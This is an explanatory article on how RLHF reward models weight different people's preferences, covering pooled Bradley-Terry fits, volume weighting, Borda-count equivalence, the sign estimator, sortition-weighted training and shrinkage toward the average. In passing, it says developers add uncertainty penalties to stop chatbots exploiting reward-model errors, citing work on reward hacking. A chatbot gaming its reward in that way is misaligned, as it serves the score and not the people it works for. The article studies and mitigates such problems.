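# Whose preferences count less when preference learning discounts uncertain or sparse data

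## How preferences are turned into a reward, and what it means to have influence

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from the choices they make. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two chatbot answers they prefer, a statistical model turns those judgments into a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Developers now also train chatbots on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. RLHF mostly handles what a computer can't check, such as style, tone and what to mention. It has to combine many people's preferences into one score, and the usual ways of doing so give some people more say than others.

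### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is one person's recorded judgment that one of two answers is better. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two main sources. Developers buy comparisons from data vendors, whose paid annotators follow long instructions and deliver in weekly batches; a smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Developers also occasionally show ordinary users two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but most developers keep only which answer was preferred. A human judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI model's judgment less than a cent, so developers now use a great deal of AI feedback. According to Lambert, companies still treat their human data as a major technical advantage.

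Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that preference data lack the common ballot that voters share in an election. Each annotator sees a tiny sample of the possible answers, nothing guarantees which annotators judge which answers, and the annotators may not resemble the public. They also need not all give the same number of comparisons.

The developer next fits a reward model, a model that learns from comparisons to give each answer a score predicting what people prefer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

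$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2.

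Fitting the model means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently that minimize the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer that the person chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the one they rejected. If the chosen answer already scores 2 higher, the comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 lower, the comparison adds 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the recorded choice.

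The index $i$ runs over comparisons, and no symbol in the sum stands for a person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the judgments but never enters the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the underlying assumption that all annotators choose according to one common set of scores. When annotators don't share the same scores, Liu and colleagues see the main difficulty as deciding what to estimate. It could be an average across people, a separate reward for each subgroup or person, or a compromise that is robust to their differences.

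A pooled fit trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons and counts each comparison equally. Developers can weight comparisons differently. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so OpenAI averaged the loss within each prompt to keep prompts with many answers from dominating. This correction gives prompts equal weight but doesn't do the same for annotators.

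The finished reward model can steer a chatbot in several ways. In best-of-N sampling the chatbot writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In full RLHF the developer retrains the chatbot to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible $\pi$ multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales. Take two answers that the old chatbot gave equally often, with scores 2 apart. At $\tau = 1$ the retrained chatbot gives the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other, and at $\tau = 0.5$ about 55 times as often. A moderate lead in the reward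 can become near-total dominance in what users read, so it matters a good deal whose comparisons produced the lead. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is again a sum with one term per comparison.)

### Influence and service quality

A person's influence is how much the learned reward would change if that person's preferences were different. A related quantity in statistics, the influence function, is the rate at which a fitted model's parameters change when the weight on one data point changes slightly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes it for reward models. For comparison $i$ it equals $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell_i$, where $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ is the slope of that comparison's loss and $H$ is the curvature of the total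 loss, which reflects how firmly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. A person's influence, as defined here, covers all of their comparisons at once and measures the effect of changing their answers rather than the weight on an answer.

The thought experiment changes one person's answers and holds everyone else's fixed. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, defend the same rule for measuring voting power. They imagine a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain reliably follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

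Many chatbot users are in that man's position. Someone who has never given a comparison, but who likes what most annotators like, will get answers that suit them. They have no influence but high service quality, which is how well the finished system predicts or satisfies a given person. The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar line between power and luck, which he took to be "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (reported in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*).

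Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which people can have as much influence as everyone else and still be served badly. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and that everyone gives the same number of comparisons. If one low-income student changed her mind, the scores would move about as far as if one high-income student changed his, so the two have equal influence. But the low-income students still lose information they need to pay for college.

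Some philosophers would deny that outvoted people have equal power. Arash Abizadeh argues that belonging to a standing majority is a kind of power, since its members can count on others to act with them. Ingham and Kolodny test this on an electorate in which 2,000,001 white voters outvote 1,000,000 black voters on white supremacy every time. They say the black voters plainly have a complaint, which may rest on oppression or on the white majority's power as a group. But a single white voter who switched sides would change the result no more than a single black voter who did. Lukes and Haglund object to the word "luck" for a different reason. They say it hides the institutions that keep making outcomes suit the same people year after year.

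The distinction between influence and service holds despite both disputes, but together they show that equal influence doesn't excuse bad service. Too little influence and poor service also have different remedies. If some people have too little influence, the developer has to combine the data differently. If people have fair influence but still get poor service, reweighting may not help, and separate reward models for different users might do more.

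### Low activity, unusual tastes and small groups

A low-activity user has supplied few comparisons, whatever their tastes. An atypical user has preferences that differ from most people's, however much data they supplied. A minority group is a small fraction of the population or of the annotators whose members have preferences or traits in common.

One person can fit all three descriptions, but fitting one doesn't imply fitting the others. A man who answers one feedback request a year and likes what everybody likes is low-activity but typical. A woman who rates answers every day and detests bullet points is very active and atypical, and she need not belong to any group that shares her dislike. The low-income students in the Pell Grant case are a minority of the company's customers, but they could be a much larger share of all college applicants. Their preferences on most other questions,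 such as how to structure an essay, may be typical.

These differences determine who loses influence under a given method. Of the two people, discounting sparse data affects only the man with one comparison a year, while discounting dissent affects only the woman who hates bullet points.

### Too little data, disagreement and indecision

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and shrinks as more is collected. If a person prefers brief answers 70% of the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with 5 comparisons and about 6.5 with 50.

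Disagreement is variation between people's judgments of the same answers, and more data does not remove it. The direct way to measure it is to have several people judge the same comparison and record the split, so a seven-to-three vote becomes a label of 0.7 instead of a plain win. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from four public datasets. Disagreement also differs from mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates labels that logically contradict each other from honest differences of opinion, such as one annotator grading the weaker answer "normal" and another "bad".

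People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the answers all came from a study of personalized chatbots, but the inconsistency is substantial.

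Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this sort of inconsistency has several causes. Some annotators have no view and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Consistency is also a limited test, since two perfectly consistent annotators may disagree only because one reads "helpful" as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Excluding inconsistent annotators can also change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

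A pooled fit does not distinguish disagreement from indecision. Suppose 60 of 100 comparisons favor answer A over answer B. The split could arise because 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or because all 100 people are torn and each would pick A six times in ten. The fitted gap between the scores is $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$ in both cases.

### Ten people and one pair of answers

A small example makes it possible to compare the methods on the same data. Ten people judge one pair of answers, A and B.

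| People | Comparisons each | Choice | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | always A | 200 |
| 6 | 5 | always B | 30 |

By people, B leads 6 to 4. By comparisons, A leads 200 to 30.

The 50 comparisons stand for one kind of choice, such as between a brief answer and a detailed one, that recurs in different conversations, since nobody would really judge a single pair 50 times. Each person in the example always makes the same choice, so all the variation in the data comes from disagreement between people. The low-activity users are the majority here, with six who prefer B against four who prefer A.

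People can lose influence in four ways. The first is through volume, because when every comparison counts equally, people who give few comparisons add little to the total. The second is shrinkage, which moves an estimate based on little data toward the average of a larger group, so a less active user looks average. The third is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers an answer's score because the score is uncertain and so disadvantages people who like that answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a related discount, lowering rewards where human annotations vary. The fourth is agreement filters, which drop or downweight disputed comparisons and dissenting annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly assumes that "a latent true preference exists", estimates each annotator's reliability on that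 basis, and gives consistent judgments more weight in training.

Some of this discounting is deliberate. Developers add uncertainty penalties to stop a chatbot from exploiting errors in its reward, and they filter annotators to remove careless work, though a filter can also unintentionally remove honest dissent. People who supply more comparisons gain influence without anyone deciding that they should, because the comparisons are added up. Statisticians choose shrinkage because it reduces error on average, and people with little data lose influence as a side effect.

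## What an ordinary pooled reward model counts

A pooled fit adds up one loss term per comparison. Sorting the terms by person doesn't change the fit, but it makes the weights visible. If person $i$ gave $N_i$ comparisons and $\bar L_i(\theta)$ is the average loss on them, then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i N_i\, \bar L_i(\theta).$$

Each person's weight is the number of comparisons they gave.

### Weight by volume

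In the ten-person example, the only number to fit is the gap $g$ between the scores of A and B. The loss is smallest when the predicted share of choices for A equals the recorded share. So $\sigma(g) = 200/230 \approx 0.87$, and $g = \ln(200/30) \approx 1.90$ in favor of A. If each person counted once, the share for A would be 4 in 10 and the gap would be $\ln(6/4) \approx 0.41$ in favor of B.

Suppose a chatbot gives A and B equally often before the developer retrains it at $\tau = 1$. After retraining, it gives A about 6.7 times as often as B if the developer used the pooled reward, but gives B 1.5 times as often as A if the developer used the per-person reward.

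The table shows how far one person can move the predicted share for A by changing their mind.

| Change | Pooled fit | Each person counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| One person with 50 comparisons switches from A to B | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| One person with 5 comparisons switches from B to A | 0.89 | 0.50 |

In the pooled fit, the active person moves the share by 22 percentage points and the low-activity person moves it by 2. When each person counts once, both move it by 10. It would take 41 people with five comparisons each to outvote the four active people.

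Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. A pooled fit has exactly the same effect on people's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, picks one of the people who labeled it and follows that person's choice. Each person's chance of being picked equals their share of the labels. In the example, each active person has a 22% chance and each low-activity person a 2% chance.

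The proof assumes that how much each person likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the annotators judged. It also assumes that the chatbot picks between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. If a developer optimizes harder, with a small $\tau$ or best-of-N sampling, the chatbot picks the leading side's answer more often than the reward model predicts.

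A person's share of the comparisons can differ from topic to topic. Someone who gave few comparisons overall may have given most of the pool's comparisons about tax law, in which case their preferences dominate the reward on that topic. If a developer adds AI judgments to the same pool, every person's share shrinks.

### How uneven contributions are

In early pools, a few people could provide most of the data. Bai and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that about 20 crowdworkers provided about 80% of Anthropic's data, so each of them had on average about 4% of the total weight.

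That was one company's data in 2022, and later research datasets draw on many more people. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, has 3,603 annotators, who contributed a median of 67 comparisons each, though some gave far more. One recent study took 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, an average of about 41 each, from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people from many countries talked with chatbots and scored the answers. Companies rarely publish such counts for the comparisons they buy, so outsiders can't tell how concentrated today's commercial pools are.

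Some of the inequality comes from how researchers process the data. PRISM's participants scored several answers at once, and the recent study turned each pair of answers with different scores into a comparison. Four answers can yield six comparisons, but two can yield only one. A person who happened to see more answers per question therefore gets more weight, even if they gave opinions on no more questions than others did.

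Unequal volume tilts the reward systematically only if active people want different things from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues checked something similar when they summarized 44 cases from their own annotators, first by averaging the cases directly and then by averaging within each annotator first so that prolific annotators wouldn't dominate. The results differed by less than one point in every category. This small check involved no reward model, but it shows that skewed volume can be harmless. It does harm in the ten-person example because the active people are exactly those who prefer A.

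### Dividing by each person's count

The obvious correction is to divide each comparison's loss by $N_i$, the number of comparisons made by the same person. Each person then contributes their average loss to the total, and the ten-person example gives 0.41 for B. The developer only needs to know who made each comparison.

The price is variance. After the division, each comparison from a low-activity person weighs 1/5 and each comparison from an active person 1/50. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative as a weighted set:

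$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{10^2}{200 \cdot (1/50)^2 + 30 \cdot (1/5)^2} = \frac{100}{1.28} \approx 78.$$

The 230 comparisons now carry as much information as 78 would, so standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.7. The formula treats comparisons as independent draws that vary by chance. Everyone in the example answers consistently, so the division does not actually reduce precision there. Real people do waver, which makes five answers from one person a noisy guide to what they want.

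The calculation changes if the ten people are a sample from a larger public. Fifty comparisons from one man reveal his tastes precisely but contain little information about anyone else's. Applying the same formula to people, with their comparison counts as weights, gives

$$\frac{230^2}{4 \cdot 50^2 + 6 \cdot 5^2} \approx 5.2.$$

For estimating the public's preferences, the pooled fit has an effective sample of about five people, while the divided fit has all ten. Whether division makes the reward noisier or steadier therefore depends on whether answers vary more within each person or between people.

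Dividing by $N_i$ equalizes each person's total weight but not their weight on each topic. Suppose one woman gave five comparisons, all on medical questions, and another gave 50, of which five were medical. After the division, the first woman has ten times as much weight on medical questions as the second, because 90% of the second woman's weight is on other subjects.

Equal weights also don't guarantee that the system serves everyone well. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and calculated how each would fare under several rules. Under the pooled fit, a lottery that gives everyone the same chance, and even the rule that maximizes total welfare, some people did worse than if the chatbot had picked answers at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person prevented this but lowered the average.

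### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, built the division by $N_i$ into a training method called Democratic Preference Optimization. To make the annotators resemble the US public, they also borrowed a procedure that organizers use to select citizens' assemblies. A lottery draws a panel that matches the population on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Among the lotteries that meet these quotas, the procedure picks the one that gives the person least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

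The method comes in two versions. Hard Panel draws one panel of 145 people and trains only on their comparisons. Soft Panel keeps everyone and weights person $i$ by $\pi_i$, their chance of being drawn:

$$L_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \pi_i} \sum_i \pi_i\, \bar L_i(\theta).$$

This equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might have drawn. Sana and colleagues describe dividing by $N_i$ as "one person, one voice", and $\pi_i$ then adjusts for demographics.

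They compared five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, using data from PRISM.

| Condition | Comparisons | People | Divides by $N_i$ | Demographic adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none | no | none |
| Full PRISM | 57,750 | 1,394 | no | none |
| US-Rep | 9,541 | 230 | no | PRISM's own US-representative subset |
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 145 | yes | one panel drawn by lottery |
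| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 1,394 | yes | weights from the same lottery |

The test used principles that the PRISM participants did not help write. These came from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them, producing a public constitution of 75 clauses. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, all five models answered them, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order.

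Soft Panel beat Full PRISM in 52.0% of the rankings, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. Hard Panel beat Full PRISM in 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) and US-Rep in 57.6% (56.1% to 59.2%). The overall order was Hard Panel, US-Rep, Soft Panel, Full PRISM and Base, and was the same for two smaller models.

These results don't isolate the effect of dividing by $N_i$, because both conditions that divide also adjust for demographics. The cleanest contrast is between Soft Panel and Full PRISM, which use the same comparisons, but the 0.520 reflects both changes. It may also understate their effect, because each comparison's weight was relative to the others in its training batch of about 33. A batch of lightly weighted comparisons therefore moved the model about as much as a batch of heavily weighted ones.

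Hard Panel's larger lead has other possible causes. Every model got the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times and the Full PRISM model went through its large one twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as in the other conditions. The models still finished in the same order, although the Hard Panel model still saw its data about 12 times. US-Rep, which doesn't divide by $N_i$, also beat Soft Panel, which does. This suggests that either the choice of people or the repeated passes mattered more than the division. The confidence intervals reflect variation between rankings, but not the chance involved in drawing the panel by lottery. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States.

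### Strong and weak preferences

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that even if everyone gives the same number of comparisons, a pooled fit weights people by how decided they are, so it doesn't average their preferences.

A person's utility for an answer is how much they like it, measured on the scale of Bradley-Terry scores. Someone whose utility is 5 higher for A than for B picks A 99.3% of the time. Each person has a vector $\beta$ that lists how much they value each feature of an answer, and $X$ is the difference in features between the two answers. A person with vector $\beta$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(X^\top \beta)$. The target is the average of $\beta$ over people, because a reward built from it ranks answers by average utility.

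The pooled fit finds one vector $\hat\beta$ for everybody. Setting the slope of its loss to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top \hat\beta)\, X\big] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top \beta)\, X\big],$$

so the fitted choice rates match the recorded ones, feature by feature. If $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a result called Stein's lemma turns $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X^\top b)X]$ into $\Sigma b\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X^\top b)]$ for any vector $b$. Applying it to both sides and canceling $\Sigma$ leaves

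$$\hat\beta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big].$$

The slope $\sigma'(z)$ equals $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is the variance of a choice made with probability $\sigma(z)$. It is 0.25 for a person who is equally likely to choose either option, 0.09 for one who makes the same choice 90% of the time, and about 0.01 for one who does so 99% of the time. The fit therefore averages people's preferences, giving more weight to people whose choices vary more.

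A person with a lower weight can still pull the fit harder, because the weight multiplies $\beta$, and $\beta$ is longer for more decided people. With independent features of variance 1, a person whose $\beta$ has length 1 gets a weight of 0.21 and pulls with a force of 0.21. A person whose $\beta$ is ten times as long gets a weight of 0.039 and pulls with a force of 0.39, so preferences ten times as strong pull about twice as hard. For normally distributed features, the pull levels off at about 0.40 as the weight falls toward zero. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that extremely decided people "are ignored" in the limit is therefore wrong in this case.

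They illustrate the problem with two types of people and one option, whose alternative has utility zero for everyone. Let 70% of people give the option a utility of 1 and 30% a utility of −5. The mean utility is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8,$$

so on average people are worse off with it. But they choose it with probability

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 0.514.$$

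The option wins 51.4% of comparisons, and the pooled fit gives it the higher score. Each opponent moves the choice rate about twice as far from 50% as each supporter does, but dislikes the option five times as strongly as each supporter likes it. If opponents disliked it a thousand times as much, it would still win 51.2% of comparisons, because each opponent can reject it at most 100% of the time.

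Whether the opponents have lost influence depends on the standard of comparison. The option would win a headcount vote with 70%. The pooled fit gives the opponents more say than a headcount does, because they always choose the same side while the supporters' choices vary, but it gives them less say than average utility does.

Comparisons record how consistently people choose. Using average utility also assumes that people who choose more consistently care more, which is often false. Someone may always pick the answer without spelling mistakes but hardly mind the other one. A patient may be torn between two answers about her treatment, and choose inconsistently, because so much depends on it.

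### A different loss function

Aouad and colleagues propose a sign estimator, which replaces the $\log \sigma$ loss with the number of comparisons in which the reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The size of the error no longer matters, and the estimator needs no record of who made which comparison.

An ordinary pooled reward model recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences are symmetric around the average. This means that for every group of people who like an answer more than average by some amount, an equally large group likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, an answer with higher average utility also wins more than half of its comparisons, so counting wins is enough to recover the ranking. Many standard economic models of varied preferences satisfy this assumption.

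In the 70–30 case, 70% of people are 1.8 above the mean and 30% are 4.2 below it. The sign estimator and the pooled fit both pick the option that wins 51.4% of comparisons. With only one pair of answers, the two methods always agree, because both favor whichever answer won more often.

They can differ when one set of feature weights has to fit many pairs. Aouad and colleagues give a symmetric example with two features, which might be detail and formality. Half of the people have $\beta = (2, -1)$, so they like detail and dislike formality. The other half have $\beta = (0, 1)$ and care only about formality. On average, people value detail at 1 and formality at 0. The detail-lovers have stronger preferences, so the pooled fit gives them less weight, 0.14 against 0.21 for the others. It then values formality at about 23% of detail instead of 0, while the sign estimator gets the direction of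 the average preferences right.

To test the method on more realistic preferences, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", simulated people based on long survey interviews with real ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over another on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and computed a utility vector for each twin and the true average from these estimates. The researchers then sampled users from the 200, generated five comparisons from each, and fitted a reward to these comparisons. The pooled fit disagreed with the true average about 12% of the time and the sign estimator about 8%. When they increased the variance of the twins' preferences twelvefold, the error rates rose to 18% and 11%.

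The simulated preferences weren't perfectly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from the symmetry it assumes. The result still depends on a language model's predictions of what survey respondents would prefer. Each user gave the same number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when some users give more than others. In the ten-person example, the sign estimator counts 200 comparisons for A and 30 against it, so it picks A.

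No loss function can, in general, determine from comparisons alone which option is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations whose members always choose the option they like better. In the first, half prefer B to A by 3 and half prefer A by 1, so B is better on average. In the second, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, so A is better. Both populations split 50–50, so their comparisons are indistinguishable. A method that gets one right must get the other wrong, unless it uses information from outside the comparisons or an assumption such as symmetry.

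### The voting rule inside the fit

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, a pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and answer pairs drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For each answer $a$, the slope of the loss is zero when

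$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $c$. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ and the right side is the number it actually has. An answer with more wins needs a higher score to make the two sides match.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red beats green 5–0 and loses to blue 2–3, winning 7 comparisons in total. Blue beats both others 3–2, winning 6, and green wins 2. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores red highest because nobody ranks it last, even though three people rank blue first.

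Siththaranjan and colleagues extend the theorem from comparisons to people by assuming that each person is equally likely to supply any comparison. The extension fails when some people supply more comparisons than others. If the three people who prefer blue judge every pair twice and the other two judge every pair once, blue has 12 wins and red has 10. The fitted model still follows Borda count, but the count gives equal weight to each comparison instead of each person.

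Borda count also explains why strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. If information about Pell Grants is the most useful thing the chatbot could tell a low-income student, it gets the top percentile from her, whether it is far more useful than the next item or only slightly more. The researchers add that this can be a safeguard, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

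*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests that this kind of averaging may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average", apart from any safety training. This explanation would fit the color example, where the acceptable second choice wins. The paper presents it as a consequence of the theorem and doesn't test it against other explanations.

### Comparison-anonymity

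The Borda result depends on a property that Siththaranjan and colleagues call comparison-anonymity. A rule has this property if its outcome never changes when two people trade some of their comparisons and each still has a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranks B first, A second and C third, and Ben ranks C first, A second and B third. If they trade their comparisons of A and B, Ana's ranking becomes A, B, C and Ben's becomes C, B, A. The pool of comparisons is the same, but a rule that counts first places can give a different outcome, because B has lost one and A has gained one.

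A pooled reward model is fit without information about which comparisons came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a voting rule is comparison-anonymous exactly when its result depends only on the share of people who prefer each option in each pair. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only Borda count and its rescalings meet this condition.

Ordinary anonymity is a weaker requirement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) defines it as requiring that the outcome stay the same if two voters swap their whole ballots, which rules out any voting system that gives some people's votes more weight than others'. When everyone ranks everything once, a comparison-anonymous rule is also anonymous in this sense.

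The two kinds of anonymity differ when some people supply more comparisons than others. If one of the active people in the ten-person example swaps preferences with one of the low-activity people, the first now picks B 50 times and the second picks A five times. The share for A drops from 0.87 to 0.67, even though four people still prefer A and six still prefer B. The fit is therefore not anonymous between people, though it is anonymous between comparisons, because it would treat 50 comparisons from one person exactly like five from each of ten people. Dividing by $N_i$ makes people interchangeable in the example, but a comparison's weight then depends on who made it. The example doesn't settle whether people have a moral claim to be interchangeable.

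### Whose uncertainty?

The plain pooled fit gives an undecided person's comparisons as much influence as anyone else's, so it doesn't discount uncertain people if "uncertain" means undecided. Suppose an eleventh person joins the example and gives 50 comparisons, picking A and B 25 times each. The share for A becomes 225 out of 280, or 0.80. If she always picked A instead, the share would rise by 9 percentage points, and if she always picked B, it would fall by 9. If she leaned slightly to one side, the fit would even give her more influence relative to the strength of her preference than it gives a decided person.

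"Uncertain" can also describe the developer, who knows little about a person with five comparisons. The pooled fit doesn't represent this epistemic uncertainty because it doesn't estimate what each person wants, so it can't reduce anyone's weight for being hard to estimate. The six people who prefer B lose because they supplied 30 comparisons against 200, and they would lose by the same margin if the developer knew for certain what each of them wanted.

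## Shrinkage: when people with little data are treated as average

To give each person their own reward function, or to group people with similar preferences, a developer has to estimate what each person wants. Most people have supplied very few comparisons, so developers usually shrink each estimate toward the average of a larger group. Shrinkage makes predictions more accurate for most people, but the errors it adds fall mainly on people who have supplied little data and have unusual preferences.

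### The formula

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a woman prefers brief answers to detailed ones. She has given $n$ comparisons and chose the brief answer in a share $\bar y$ of them. The average share across all users is $m$. The shrunk estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar y + \frac{k}{n+k}\,m.$$

In the estimate of a person's preferences, the average across people counts as much as $k$ of that person's own comparisons. With $k = 20$, a person's own data gets 20% of the weight if they have made 5 comparisons and 71% if they have made 50.

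The best value of $k$ follows from the two ways the estimate can go wrong. Let $a$ be the weight on the woman's own data and $p$ her true rate. Her recorded share differs from $p$ by chance, with variance $V_w/n$, where $V_w$ is the variance of a single choice. The average differs from $p$ by the same amount however much data she gives. The expected squared error is

$$a^2\,\frac{V_w}{n} + (1-a)^2\,(p-m)^2.$$

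Averaged over everyone with $n$ comparisons, $(p-m)^2$ becomes $V_b$, the variance of true rates between people. The error is then smallest at

$$a = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w/n} = \frac{n}{n + V_w/V_b},$$

so the best $k$ is $V_w/V_b$. It is large when people waver a lot but resemble one another, and small when each person is steady but they differ.

A $k$ of 20 suits a population whose members pick brief answers 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between individuals. For people with five comparisons, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 22 points if the developer uses only those comparisons, 11 points if the developer assumes everyone is average, and 10 points with shrinkage. Most of shrinkage's improvement over using only the five comparisons therefore comes from the average.

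The gain varies greatly from person to person. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for a person who matches the average and for one who prefers brief answers 90% of the time.

| True rate | Comparisons | Own data only | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 13 | 32 |
| 90% | 50 | 4 | 12 |

The estimate for the atypical person is about 58% with five comparisons and about 79% with 50, which is still too low but much closer to the true value. Low activity alone does no harm here, since the typical person with five comparisons gains more than anyone.

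For a person with five comparisons, shrinkage estimates less accurately than their own data alone only if their true rate is below 26% or above 74%. About one person in forty in this population is outside that range. A test that reports average accuracy will show a clear improvement but won't show the loss for these people.

### Adding up shrunk estimates

The formula is meant to predict each person's preferences. If a developer also uses the shrunk estimates to build one shared reward, people with little data lose influence over it.

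In the ten-person example, four active people prefer A and six low-activity people prefer B. With $k = 20$ and $m = 0.4$, the share for A when each person counts once, the estimated rate for A is 0.83 for each active person and 0.32 for each low-activity person. The average of the ten estimates is 0.52, so A now leads although six of the ten people prefer B. An active person who switched sides would move this average by 7 percentage points, and a low-activity person would move it by 2. Without shrinkage, each would move it by 10.

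The estimates also depend on the choice of $m$. If the developer sets $m$ to the pooled share of 0.87, the estimate for each low-activity person rises to 0.70, and six people who have never chosen A appear to prefer it.
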